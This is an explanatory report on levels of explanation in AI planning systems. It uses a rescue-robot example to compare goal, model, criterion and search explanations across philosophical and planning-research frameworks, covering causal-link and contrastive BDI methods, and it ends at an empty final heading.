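# Levels of explanation in AI planning systems: goals, planning models and optimisation criteria

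## What does a planning system work with, and what can one ask about its plans?

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the planner, works out a course of action in advance. Someone gives the planner a description of the current situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and it looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Smith, in *Planning as an Iterative Process* (2012), gives a demanding example, the activities of NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. There are more goals than a rover can meet, and the planner must also allow for time, limited resources, preferences and uncertainty.

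People who receive a plan often want to know why it looks the way it does, and research on explainable planning tries to build systems that can answer them. An answer can draw on the goal, the description of the world, the standard for ranking plans, or how the planner searched for a plan. A small invented example makes these parts of a planning system easier to tell apart.

### A rescue robot at a base

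A rescue robot has to deliver a first-aid kit to a site, take a photo at a lookout and finish at its base. It can reach the site through a tunnel or by a road. The tunnel is quicker but uses more energy. The battery holds 30 units of energy unless a variant of the example changes this.

| Action | Minutes | Energy units |
|---|---|---|
| Load the kit | 1 | 0 |
| Base to site by tunnel, or back | 4 | 9 |
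| Base to site by road, or back | 10 | 3 |
| Drop the kit | 1 | 0 |
| Site to lookout, or back | 6 | 2 |
| Take the photo | 1 | 1 |
| Base to lookout | 9 | 5 |
| Lookout to base | 8 | 4 |

The starting state is the set of facts that hold before the robot acts. Here, the robot and the kit are at the base, the battery is full and there is no photo. Every action has conditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the changes the action makes. To drop the kit at the site, the robot must be at the site and carrying the kit. Afterwards, the kit is at the site and the robot's hands are free. A drive needs enough energy in the battery, uses some of it and leaves the robot somewhere else.

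The goal is a condition that the final state of the plan must satisfy. One of the robot's three goals, being at the base, already holds at the start. During the plan, the robot has to leave the base and then return to it.

Objects, starting state and actions together form the planning model. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic et al., 2021) also counts the goal and the ranking of plans as part of the model. This report uses the narrower sense from here on because it is more useful for explanation. It separates answers about the goal, such as "the kit has to get to the site", from answers about the model, such as "the tunnel is open".

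The remaining two parts are the optimisation criterion and the search. The optimisation criterion is the quantity used to rank plans, such as total time or total energy. The search is how the planner looks for a plan, including its rules of thumb and its rule for when to stop.

*Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) gives a standard definition of the planning task in its simplest form. The task consists of a set of facts P, a set of actions A, a starting state I and a goal G, where I and G are both subsets of P. Each action *a* has preconditions PRE(*a*), facts ADD(*a*) that it makes true, facts DEL(*a*) that it makes false, and a cost C(*a*). The robot can carry out *a* in a state *s* if *s* contains all of PRE(*a*). The next state is then *s* without DEL(*a*) and with ADD(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions that can be carried out in order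 from I and ends in a state that contains G. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions.

This version can't represent a battery running down, because its facts are only true or false. Real planning languages add numeric variables to track quantities such as charge.

### How PDDL writes a task down

Most researchers write planning tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file describes the kinds of objects, the possible relations between them, and the actions with their conditions and effects. The problem file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. One domain file can work with many problem files, so the robot's base could keep the same domain file for driving, loading and photographing and write a new problem file for each morning's errands.

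In *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long (2003) extended the language to cover time and numeric resources for the 2002 international planning competition. One of their examples, a rover, is similar to the rescue robot. Its "navigate" action lasts as long as the trip between two points, requires enough energy for the trip and subtracts that energy at the start. They also added the optimisation criterion, which PDDL calls the metric, as an optional line in the problem file. A modeller can change that line from "minimise total time" to "minimise energy used" without changing anything else.

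Total time is built into the planning language, but any other quantity needs a counter that the actions in the domain file update. Fox and Long give the example of a vehicle domain that tracks fuel but not distance. A planner can minimise fuel there, but it cannot minimise distance until somebody rewrites the actions. Explanations are limited in the same way. If the robot's actions did not record energy, no answer about the tunnel could refer to energy, even if the person asking cared about it.

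PDDL deliberately does not specify how a planner should search. McDermott's maxim was "physics, not advice", which Fox and Long take to mean that the language should describe the world without hints about how to find a solution. Two planners can therefore produce different plans from identical files, and nothing in the files explains the difference.

### Valid plans and optimal plans

A plan is valid if every action's conditions hold when the action is carried out and the goal holds at the end. A valid plan is optimal for a given criterion if no other valid plan does better on that criterion. The robot's two main plans illustrate how much the choice of criterion matters. In both, the robot loads the kit, drives to the site, drops the kit, goes on to the lookout, takes the photo and returns to base. They differ only in how the robot reaches the site. The table gives running totals of minutes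 and energy for each plan.

| After this step | Tunnel: minutes | Tunnel: energy | Road: minutes | Road: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the kit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base to site | 5 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Drop the kit | 6 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Site to lookout | 12 | 11 | 18 | 5 |
| Take the photo | 13 | 12 | 19 | 6 |
| Lookout to base | 21 | 16 | 27 | 10 |

Both plans are valid and stay well within the battery's 30 units. The tunnel plan is the fastest possible, at 21 minutes, while the road plan uses the least energy, at 10 units. The starting state, actions and goal are the same in both cases, so changing only the criterion changes which plan is best.

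Many valid plans are not optimal on either measure. For example, the robot could load the kit, visit the lookout first, go on to the site and come home through the tunnel. That takes 1 + 9 + 1 + 6 + 1 + 4 = 22 minutes and 5 + 1 + 2 + 9 = 17 units, slightly worse than the main tunnel plan on both measures. The plan is still valid because the kit is delivered, the photo is taken and the robot returns home.

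The planning competition scores a plan by dividing the cost of the best plan by the cost of the plan itself, and an unsolved task scores 0. With time as the cost, the lookout-first plan scores 21/22, or about 0.95, and the road plan 21/27, or 0.78. *GenePlan* (2026), a system that uses language models to evolve planning programs, uses the same score in its tests. Fast Downward, a well-known classical planner, averaged 0.93 in those tests with a 30-minute limit, which means that even a good planner can fall short of the best plan on some tasks or fail to solve them.

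Validity is much easier to establish than optimality. A checking program only has to step through the plan and test each condition in turn, regardless of how the plan was produced. Showing that a plan is optimal requires ruling out every better plan, which takes a guarantee about the search. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used a validity checker called VAL on plans written by language models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 245 of 360 tasks, against 234 for the strongest classical planner in the comparison. The test covered satisficing planning, in which any valid plan is acceptable.

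Some methods offer such guarantees. Many planners guide their search with a heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal from a given state. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) explains that certain search algorithms always return an optimal plan if this estimate never exceeds the true cost. For the robot, one such estimate ignores the kit and counts only the trip for the photo: 9 minutes out, 1 for the photo and 8 back. The total is 18 minutes, which is below the true minimum of 21.

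In practice, Krarup and colleagues note, a planner commonly returns a valid plan that is not optimal, and the outcome depends on its search strategy, its heuristic and the available time and memory. A planner may also ignore the optimisation criterion altogether. Fox and Long report that many entrants in the 2002 competition did roughly this, looking for a plan that met the goal and using the metric only afterwards to evaluate it. So "minimise total time" in the problem file is weak evidence that the planner chose the tunnel because it saves time.

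### Asking why

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists questions that people may ask about a plan. They may ask why the planner did a certain thing, why it did not do something else, or why its proposal is cheaper, safer or more efficient than their own. If the planner finds no plan, they may ask why the task is impossible. Once a plan is under way and events do not go as expected, they may ask why the system needs a new plan, or why it does not.

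All of these are local questions, because they concern a particular plan or failure. Global questions are about the model as a whole or how the planner makes decisions in general. Krarup and colleagues describe a project that used a planner to automate drilling. During early development, the users mostly asked global questions, to check that the model was right. Once they trusted the model, they began asking about the reasons for specific actions.

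"Why did you do that?" is the hardest of the local questions to interpret. Fox and colleagues observe that in a long plan, the asker may have missed a later step that the action prepares for. In a short plan that is unlikely, and the question more probably means "why did you do A, when I would have done B?"

Philosophers and psychologists have studied this unstated half of the question for decades. Miller (2018) surveys social science research on explanation in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, and counts among the most important findings for builders of AI systems that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. A contrastive explanation cites what makes the difference between them.

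Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. Miller's example is the question of why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave it closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason to do that too. Similarly, "because the kit has to reach the site" explains why the robot entered the tunnel rather than staying at the base, but not why it chose the tunnel over the road, which also leads to the site.

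A contrast also reduces what an explanation must cover. Lipton argued that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely the same history, so that the differences stand out. The tunnel plan and the road plan meet this condition because they share five of their six steps, so an answer need not mention the photo or the drive home.

According to most of the literature in Miller's survey, every why-question has a foil, even when nobody states it. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree. They say that some questions come from plain curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that these call for the chain of causes that led to it. For planners the issue is mostly practical, because a program that must compare the plan with an alternative has to know which alternative is meant. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape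 of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, point out that a foil is often only partial. For example, "Why is the road not in the plan?" picks out every plan that uses the road, including some unreasonable ones.

If the asker names no foil, the program has to infer one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) offers a rule for agents that work with beliefs, desires and intentions and whose options form a tree. Roughly, a valid foil is an action that the agent could have started at the same choice point but did not, and the answer combines the factors relevant to any such foil. For the choice of route from base to site, the rule would supply the road as the foil to the tunnel. That is a sensible guess, but it would be wrong if the asker had expected the robot to visit the lookout first.

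Suppose, then, that the robot has driven into the tunnel and someone at the base asks, "Why the tunnel?" Each part of the planning system could supply an answer:

- Goal: the kit has to be at the site, and the tunnel leads there.
- Planning model: the tunnel is open, and a battery with 30 units can spare the 9 that it takes.
- Criterion: the planner ranks plans by total time, and the plan by road takes 27 minutes instead of 21.
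- Search: the planner stopped at the first valid plan it found, which happened to use the tunnel.

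## What are levels of explanation, and which part of a planner belongs to which?

Several of those four answers can be true at once, and hearing only one tells a person little about the others. Levels of explanation sort answers by the kind of thing they appeal to, so that designers can match an explanation to what the asker wanted to know. Most such schemes are much older than research on explainable planning, and the oldest is Aristotle's.

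### Aristotle's four causes

Aristotle held that we know a thing only when we know why it is so, and he distinguished four kinds of answer to a why-question. Miller illustrates them by asking why a pen contains ink:

- Material cause, or what the thing consists of: the pen's material keeps the ink from leaking out.
- Formal cause, or what makes it the kind of thing it is: this is a pen, and pens contain ink.
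- Efficient cause, or what brought it about: somebody filled the pen.
- Final cause, or what it is for: pens are for writing, and writing takes ink.

Of Aristotle's four causes, only the efficient cause is a cause in the ordinary modern sense, so it helps to think of all four as types of explanation. Miller equates efficient causes with mechanistic explanations, which cite the process that produced a result, and final causes with teleological explanations, which cite a purpose.

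According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, Aristotle thought the best candidate for the efficient cause of a bronze statue was the art of casting bronze, not the artisan, because that knowledge explains which steps the work requires. The counterpart in planning would be the search procedure, not the programmer who wrote it. A final cause doesn't need a mind. Aristotle explained the growth of sharp front teeth by their usefulness for eating, without supposing that anything wanted them to grow that way. Similarly, "the kit has to reach the site" can be a teleological explanation of the robot's drive even if the robot has no desires.

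Some things, such as Aristotle's example of an eclipse of the moon, have no final cause. The way a planner breaks a tie can also lack one. If two routes take the same time and energy and the planner picks the one that comes first in the file, the order of the file explains the choice between them, but no purpose does.

### Miller's levels for a rescue planner

Miller urges builders of explainable systems to adopt some model of levels, because the right answer depends heavily on the level at which someone asks the question. He applies Aristotle's scheme to two programs.

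One example is an imagined classifier that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles and other arthropods by features such as the number of legs. He thinks most questions about it, such as why a picture is in one group and not another, would be at the formal level. But a person who asks why the program counted eight legs instead of six is asking about the counting procedure, which is an efficient cause. The final cause is the reason somebody built or ran the classifier.

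The other program plans a robot's search and rescue mission after a disaster. Miller puts the hardware at the material level, the model that the planning tool receives at the formal level, the planning algorithm at the efficient or mechanistic level, and the plan's goal or intention at the final level.

The first level concerns goals. A rescue robot would probably have several, such as searching, taking pictures, supplying first-aid packages and returning to refuel. Miller therefore suggests that questions about goals "may be more common than in the classification algorithm example". This doesn't imply that people ask a planner about its goals more often than about its actions. Miller offers no data for either claim, so user studies are needed to test them. The reasoning is plausible, though, because a classifier usually has one purpose, which its users already know, while a planner can receive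 new goals every morning and may have to choose between them.

Miller's other suggestion concerns the choice of one action over another. He writes that this choice "may depend on the particular optimisation criteria used", such as cost versus time, and that questions about it "require efficient/mechanistic explanations". He hedges only the first claim. His sentence also mentions questions about the model, and its grammar leaves some doubt about whether they need mechanistic answers too. He probably means only the questions about actions, since he has just put the model at the formal level.

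The optimisation criterion is hard to place because Miller doesn't include it in his list of what belongs to each level. He ties it to the mechanistic level, where he put the algorithm, but PDDL puts it beside the goal in the problem file, outside any algorithm. It is therefore debatable whether "because the tunnel is quicker" is a mechanistic explanation.

Miller offers the four levels as a tool for analysing the questions a system is likely to face, some of which will matter more in one application than in another. He does not ask every system to answer at all four levels, but he does want researchers to make clear which level their explanations address.

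### Marr: what, why, how and where

David Marr, who studied vision, developed a different set of levels for explaining machines and brains that process information. He introduces them in *The Philosophy and the Approach* with the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level, computational theory, covers what the device does and why. The register adds up prices. It adds instead of multiplying because people expect four things from a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, nor should paying for them in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition. The middle level covers how the device does it, including which numerals it uses and which procedure it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out the procedure. Different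 hardware may carry out the same one, as when a child adds with a pencil the way the register does with transistors.

The levels constrain each other only loosely, and Marr points out that some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them. The eye's physical mechanisms are the main explanation for the afterimage people see after looking at a light bulb. An explanation of why a line drawing of a cube seems to flip back and forth should mention that the drawing has two plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

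The computational level covers the whole step from task to plan, so a planner's goal, planning model and criterion all belong to it. The search belongs to the middle level. McDermott's maxim for PDDL, "physics, not advice", makes almost the same distinction. The stopping rule is harder to place, because a planner that stops at the first valid plan and one that continues until it has proved a plan optimal differ in both what they compute and how they compute it.

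The word "goal" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Marr's top level includes the goal of the computation, which for a planner is to find a good plan. The robot's goal, having the kit at the site, is part of the planner's input. Miller's two examples differ in the same way. The final cause of his classifier is the reason for running the program, but the final cause in his planning example is the goal inside the plan.

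Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, turns Marr's levels into questions and asks who needs answers to which. "What" and "why" belong to the computational level, "how" to the algorithmic level and "where" to the hardware. His main example is a machine-learning system that estimates the risk of a loan:

- The bank teller who types in an applicant's details needs to know what goes in and what comes out.
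- The employee who decides on the loan, the applicant, the regulator and the earlier borrowers whose data trained the system mostly need to know why.
- The developers need to know how the system works and where its processes run.

Zednik uses "why" to mean how the system's behaviour relates to the world. He retells a probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but only because the friendly tanks were photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. A planner can go wrong in a similar way. The tunnel plan may follow correctly from a planning model in which the tunnel is open, even though the real tunnel is flooded.

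Zednik bases these pairings on what each role requires, and he allows exceptions. Someone whose data a company holds may care where the computer is, because laws differ between countries. Investigators of a fatal crash may need to find the component that stored a self-driving car's last data. For the rescue robot, his scheme suggests that the coordinator at the base will mostly ask why and the planner's developers will mostly ask how. However, he wrote about machine learning and did not test this on planners.

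### Dennett: three ways to predict a machine

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three stances that a person playing chess against a computer could take to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would work out the move from the physical state of the machine. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, the player would ask which move is most rational, given the computer's goals, constraints and information.

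For Dennett, the intentional stance is useful to someone playing against a chess computer, the design stance to someone redesigning it and the physical stance to someone repairing it. He thought the best chess computers were already too complex in 1971 for their designers to predict from the design stance. He also regarded the choice of stance as practical, since whether the computer "really" has beliefs makes no difference to the prediction.

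A person predicting the rescue robot's behaviour from the intentional stance would need to know its three goals, the facts about routes and battery, and its preference for saving time. They would then predict that it will take the tunnel, because that is the most rational plan. So the intentional stance, like Marr's computational level, combines goal, planning model and criterion. The search belongs to the design stance. Hardware usually belongs to the physical stance, although an engineer who treats a transistor as a part with a function is still taking the design stance.

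The intentional stance assumes that the system's design is optimal, which is a weakness when it is applied to planners. Many planners in the 2002 competition ignored the optimisation criterion during their search. Someone could correctly predict that such a planner would choose the tunnel and still be wrong about why.

### How planning researchers divide explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues sort explanations by what they describe: the planning algorithm, the model or the plan. Their notation makes the division precise. A planning algorithm 𝔸 takes a problem Π and a desired property τ, such as optimality, and returns a plan π:

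𝔸 : Π × τ ↦ π

Algorithm-based explanations describe the steps of the algorithm 𝔸, for example with an interactive picture of the search. Model-based explanations draw on the model Π and do not depend on which algorithm found the plan. Plan-based explanations present features of the plan π, for example by summarising a long plan or describing a robot's route aloud.

"Model" has its wide sense here. A program can explain why an action is in the plan by tracing a chain from that action to the goal, and the survey counts this as a model-based explanation. Action costs are also part of Π, but the requirement to find the lowest-cost plan is part of τ, so this notation splits the optimisation criterion in two. In the robot's case, the tunnel's 4 minutes would be in Π and the instruction to find the fastest plan would be in τ.

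The survey matches algorithm-based explanations with algorithm designers, who need them for debugging. Model-based explanations are for end users and the people who write planning models. An end user may need one to follow the reasoning or to correct a false belief. For example, a coordinator may not have added up the minutes, or may wrongly believe that the tunnel is closed.

This division is still in use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats all three categories. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) separates algorithm-based from model-based explanations and classes most work in the field as model-based. Its example of an algorithm-based explanation is an online tool that draws the states a planner explores, including those from failed attempts.

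The table shows where each scheme would put the parts of a planning system. The entries for Marr and Dennett apply their ideas to a case they did not discuss.

| Part | Miller, after Aristotle | Marr | Dennett | Chakraborti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Final | Computational | Intentional | Model-based |
| Planning model | Formal | Computational | Intentional | Model-based |
| Criterion | Tied to efficient | Computational | Intentional | Split between Π and τ |
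| Search | Efficient | Algorithmic | Design | Algorithm-based |
| Hardware | Material | Hardware | Physical or design | No category |

Marr, Dennett and the planning researchers all make their main distinction between the task and the search. This helps a designer decide whether an explanation has to describe the planner's inner workings. The distinction is too coarse for the question "Why the tunnel?", because "the kit has to reach the site" (the goal), "the tunnel is open" (the planning model) and "the tunnel saves six minutes" (the optimisation criterion) all belong to the task. Only the answer about minutes explains why the robot did not take the road. Miller's scheme separates the goal from the planning model but has no clear place for the optimisation criterion.

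For planners, naming the levels after what an explanation appeals to is therefore more useful, and it gives five levels: goal, planning model, criterion, search and hardware. The hardware level will seldom matter because, as Dennett observed, people generally save physical explanations for breakdowns, such as a faulty memory chip that cut the search short.

### Kind of answer and amount of detail

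"Level" also commonly refers to how detailed a description is. Marr combines the two meanings when he asks for different kinds of explanation at different levels of description. Dennett separates them, noting that within the design stance alone, a person can treat whole strategy-generators, multipliers or single transistors as the smallest parts of the computer. Chakraborti and colleagues also list abstraction separately from the type of explanation and find examples of it in algorithm-based, model-based and plan-based work.

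In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025), the levels are mainly levels of detail. The framework turns the log of a BDI agent, which works with beliefs, desires and intentions, into a "narrative", a list of events in readable sentences. It has an implementation level for developers, a design level for software designers and a domain level for end users.

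The running example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner, up to a limit of ten a day. When the owner asks for too many, the robot refuses, and each level has its own version of events:

- Domain: the robot received a request, found that the daily limit ruled it out, and refused.
- Design: the robot adopted the goal that its owner has a beer, had no applicable plan, and formed an intention to handle the failure with a plan called "too_much_beer".
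- Implementation: twelve entries cover the numbered reasoning cycles, the program code of the available plan and the internal step that put together the text of the refusal.

Each level has its own set of events and a function that links each event to its causes at the same level, so a reader never has to switch levels to follow an explanation. A second function maps each event to the lower-level events that make it up. Causal links at different levels must agree, so if a goal explains an intention at the design level, the log entries that make up the goal must also explain those that make up the intention.

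Even so, a word can change its meaning between levels. The implementation narrative ends with the program removing the goal "because the goal is achieved", although the owner never got the beer. Here "achieved" presumably means only that the plan for refusing finished. A developer might know this, but an owner would be baffled.

The idea that these three levels suit these three audiences still needs testing. Yan and colleagues built a prototype for the implementation and design levels only and had not yet tried it with users. The prototype also cannot answer questions about why an agent did not do something, such as an explicit "why not the road?" Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in a short summary under the same title, still leave the domain level to future work.

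Amount of detail and kind of answer often go together in practice. The design level of the beer robot uses goals and beliefs, and Yan and colleagues connect it to Dennett's intentional stance. But the two can vary independently, as some possible answers to "Why the tunnel?" show:

| Level | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The kit has to reach the site. | The goal requires the kit at the site, and the robot can drop it there only if it is at the site and carrying the kit. |
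| Planning model | The tunnel is open and the battery can manage it. | The tunnel drive needs 9 units, and the battery holds 30. |
| Criterion | The tunnel is quicker. | The drive to the site takes 4 minutes by tunnel and 10 by road, and the other steps take the same time. |
| Search | The planner took the first plan it found. | After loading the kit, the planner tried the tunnel before the road and stopped when it had a complete plan. |

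A coordinator who asked about the road would learn nothing more from the longer answer about the goal.

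## What is an action in the plan for?

The robot loaded the kit because it had to drop the kit at the site later, and it can only drop a kit it is carrying. A program can work out such answers from the finished plan and the planning model, whichever search produced the plan.

### From an action to a goal

Planning researchers call the connection between the two steps a causal link. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines it as a triple: an action that makes a fact true, the fact itself, and another action that needs the fact as a condition. The goal can take the place of the second action, since it needs facts too. These are the links in the robot's tunnel plan:

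| Action | Fact it makes true | What needs that fact |
|---|---|---|
| Load the kit | The robot is carrying the kit | Drop the kit |
| Base to site by tunnel | The robot is at the site | Drop the kit; site to lookout |
| Drop the kit | The kit is at the site | Goal |
| Site to lookout | The robot is at the lookout | Take the photo; lookout to base |
| Take the photo | There is a photo | Goal |
| Lookout to base | The robot is at the base | Goal |

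To explain an action, the program follows the links until it reaches a goal. For loading the kit, it follows two links, which give the explanation "the robot loaded the kit so that it could drop it at the site, where the goal requires it to be". The explanation leaves out side effects, which are effects that no later step or goal depends on. For example, dropping the kit also frees the robot's hands, but no later step requires them to be free.

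The tunnel drive has three chains, one for each goal. In one of them, the drive puts the robot at the site, from where it can go to the lookout and then to the base. This chain gives the silly explanation that the robot left its base in order to be at its base.

The idea goes back to the early days of automated planning. *Rationale in planning* (Polyak and Tate, 1998) begins its history of it with the General Problem Solver of Newell, Shaw and Simon, which searched for actions that served an unmet goal and so connected an action with the reason for including it. HACKER, a program that Gerald Sussman described in 1974, later used knowledge of the conditions, effects and intentions behind a plan, which he called "teleology", to find and repair bugs. Tate's planner of the 1970s recorded, for example, that the scaffolding had to be up at step 6 and that step 4 put it up, so it could detect whether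 another step would interfere in between.

### Chains as proofs

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, turned these chains into formal proofs. They write CR(*s*, *p*, *s′*) when step *s* makes fact *p* true for step *s′*, and Nec(*s*) when step *s* is necessary. Two of their rules deal with causal links:

∃*g*. CR(*s*, *g*, goal) ⇒ Nec(*s*)

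∃*s′*, *p*. CR(*s*, *p*, *s′*) ∧ Nec(*s′*) ⇒ Nec(*s*)

Under the first rule, a step is necessary if it brings about part of the goal. Under the second, a step is necessary if it brings about a condition that another necessary step requires. Dropping the kit is necessary by the first rule because it puts the kit at the site. Loading the kit is necessary by the second rule because the robot must be carrying the kit to drop it.

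Their planner also works from broad tasks down to detailed ones, so it needs two more rules. A step is necessary if it belongs to the task as originally given, or if the planner added it to carry out a broader step that is itself necessary. In the paper's example, a phone user who wants to send somebody a picture asks why she has to open the photo album. Opening the album lets her select a picture, which lets her press "send by e-mail". Pressing that button is part of sending the picture, the original task.

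The broader steps also help with answers that are correct but odd. The rules could prove that the user has to send the picture because the goal is to have it attached to an e-mail. Seegebarth and colleagues thought this unreasonable, since nobody sends a picture just to have it attached. They added rules that combine "picture attached" and "e-mail sent" into "picture transferred", which is closer to what the user wants.

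Two actions sometimes have to happen in a particular order even though no causal link connects them. The robot must drop the kit before it drives to the lookout, because it has to be at the site for the drop and the drive takes it away. Planning researchers call the drive a threat to the causal link that meets the drop's location requirement. Seegebarth and colleagues include such threats in their proofs as reasons for the order.

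If the planner is sound, meaning that it returns only valid plans, these explanations are provably correct. But they are proved correct only for the planning model, so the proof would still hold if the real tunnel were flooded.

"Necessary" also has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. A step is necessary if removing it would break this particular plan, though the authors point out that a different plan may work without it. The tunnel drive is necessary in the tunnel plan even though the robot could have gone by road.

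A chain can even justify useless actions. Suppose that after its last drive home, the robot goes out to the lookout again and comes straight back. This adds 17 minutes and uses 9 more units of energy, which the battery has enough charge for. The new drive back now puts the robot at its base at the end, so it has a link to the goal, and the new drive out makes the drive back possible. The plan fails if only one of these two drives is removed, but it still works if both are.

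*Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) calls an action "backward justified" if it has a chain to the goal, and calls a plan "perfectly justified" only if no group of actions can be removed from it. Backward justification is easy to check, but checking perfect justification is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to be fast on large plans.

The gap matters in practice because planners that accept any valid plan often leave removable actions in it, according to *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*. Krarup and colleagues encountered the gap when users wanted to see a plan that included an action of their choice. The researchers could make the planner use the action in a chain that led to a goal. To rule out a removable group of actions as well, a program would have to ban one action in the group, plan again and check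 the new plan, repeating this until it found a plan with no removable group or ran out of groups to try.

Choosing a proof is harder than finding one, because a step can have many. Seegebarth and colleagues tested a prototype on a phone-assistance plan with 26 actions and 21 broader steps, allowing two seconds for each. The program found between 1 and 8,147 explanations per step, 961 on average, and it found every possible explanation for 37 of the 47. The number can grow exponentially with a step's distance from the goal, because each step may support several later ones. They suggest choosing by length, level of detail and how familiar the user is with the steps mentioned, but they did not test any of this on users.

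The method can also be used with other planners. Many planners search forward from the starting state and keep no record of causal links, but a program can reconstruct the links from the finished plan.

### When a chain is worth telling

Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. This helped the network deliver enough power without overheating when demand peaked in the evening. An operator looking at the afternoon part of the plan could easily miss that purpose, so the chain linking the action to its goal is informative. However, it doesn't explain why the switch came so early. The reason is in the planning model, where the light afternoon load left room to rearrange the flows and the evening load did not.

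In a short plan, the same kind of answer can be useless. Fox and colleagues imagine a user asking why Rover0, one of two rovers, took a rock sample. The answer "So that it can transmit the data later" is correct, but they call it naive because the plan has only twelve steps and the user can see the transmission herself. She more likely wants to know why the other rover didn't take the sample.

They are harsher about "because it got me closer to the goal", which they say is clearly no answer to "why did you do that?". It would fit almost any action in any plan. In their view, a person who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that she believes the system has and she lacks, and everyone already knows that plans are supposed to approach their goals. The answer may still describe the search accurately, since many planners pick actions by estimating the remaining distance to the goal.

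Causal chains improve on this by naming the facts involved, but they cannot explain why the plan takes one route rather than another, because the drive by road has the same causal links.

### Reading purposes off a tree

BDI agents don't need this kind of reconstruction, because their programmers specify the purposes of actions. The usual abstraction is a goal-plan tree, in which each goal has branches below it and the agent must either carry out all of them or choose one. The actions are at the ends of the branches, so a program can find out what an action is for by following the tree upwards from it.

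Michael Winikoff's example in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* is an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, its own or a colleague's. It can get decent free coffee from Ann's office if she is in. Or it can buy good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money.

The algorithm builds on an earlier mechanism by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*. To answer "why did you do X?", it collects three kinds of factor:

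- Desires are the goals above X in the tree. The algorithm leaves out any goal that merely offers a choice, because "I want kitchen coffee" already tells the asker more than "I want coffee".
- Beliefs are the conditions that made X possible, including those of earlier actions, unless an earlier action in the sequence brought them about. They also include the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
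- Valuings are preferences. If another option was available and the agent did not take it, the algorithm infers that the agent valued it less.

Suppose the agent fetched its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee there. A colleague's card was available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. "Why did you get your own card?" then yields six factors. Winikoff treats a contrastive question as a filter on them, and "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" leaves two:

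| Factor | Kind | Kept in the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee. | Desire | No, both cards serve it |
| I had my own card. | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available. | Belief | No, both options need it |
| Ann was not in her office. | Belief | No, it concerns an earlier choice |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's. | Valuing | Yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | Valuing | No, it concerns an earlier choice |

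The filter removes every goal above both the fact and the foil, along with its conditions. It also removes the conditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that X is the first thing that surprised the asker. The remaining goals and conditions belong to the point where the two courses of action diverge, or to the branch below it.

How much this shortens the answer depends on the foil. For "why your own card instead of going to the shop?", the rules would keep all six factors because the two options branch apart at the top of the tree. They would keep even Ann's absence, which has no bearing on the shop. In this example, the combined answer for an asker who names no foil also contains all six.

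The remaining valuing also explains little. The algorithm infers the preference from the choice, so "I got my own card because I prefer my own card" mostly repeats what the agent did. Winikoff notes that programmers can add each option's effects on the agent's values to the tree, which would let the algorithm explain the preference. For the coffee, these values might be price and quality.

Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* has the same limit, though it uses a different method. Their program compares the conditions of the plan that the agent used with those of a plan that would have produced the foil, then searches the agent's execution log for the event that made the foil impossible. In their version of the beer-fetching robot example, the user asks why the robot ordered beer instead of taking one from the fridge. Winikoff's method would produce the answer that there was no beer in the fridge,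 while Ex-Plan also finds when the robot detected this. But if both plans were possible, Ex-Plan may be unable to explain why the agent preferred one, unless the agent's software recorded the reason.

### Shorter answers

Contrastive explanations can't be longer than full ones, since the filter only removes factors. To measure the reduction, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each, up to five levels deep and with two to five branches at every goal. For each action, he compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for every valid foil. Once full explanations exceeded ten factors, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer, so the reduction increased with the size of the full explanation. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for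 a logistics task.

An earlier survey by Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short, and that people particularly liked explanations that included valuings.

### Do the explanations help?

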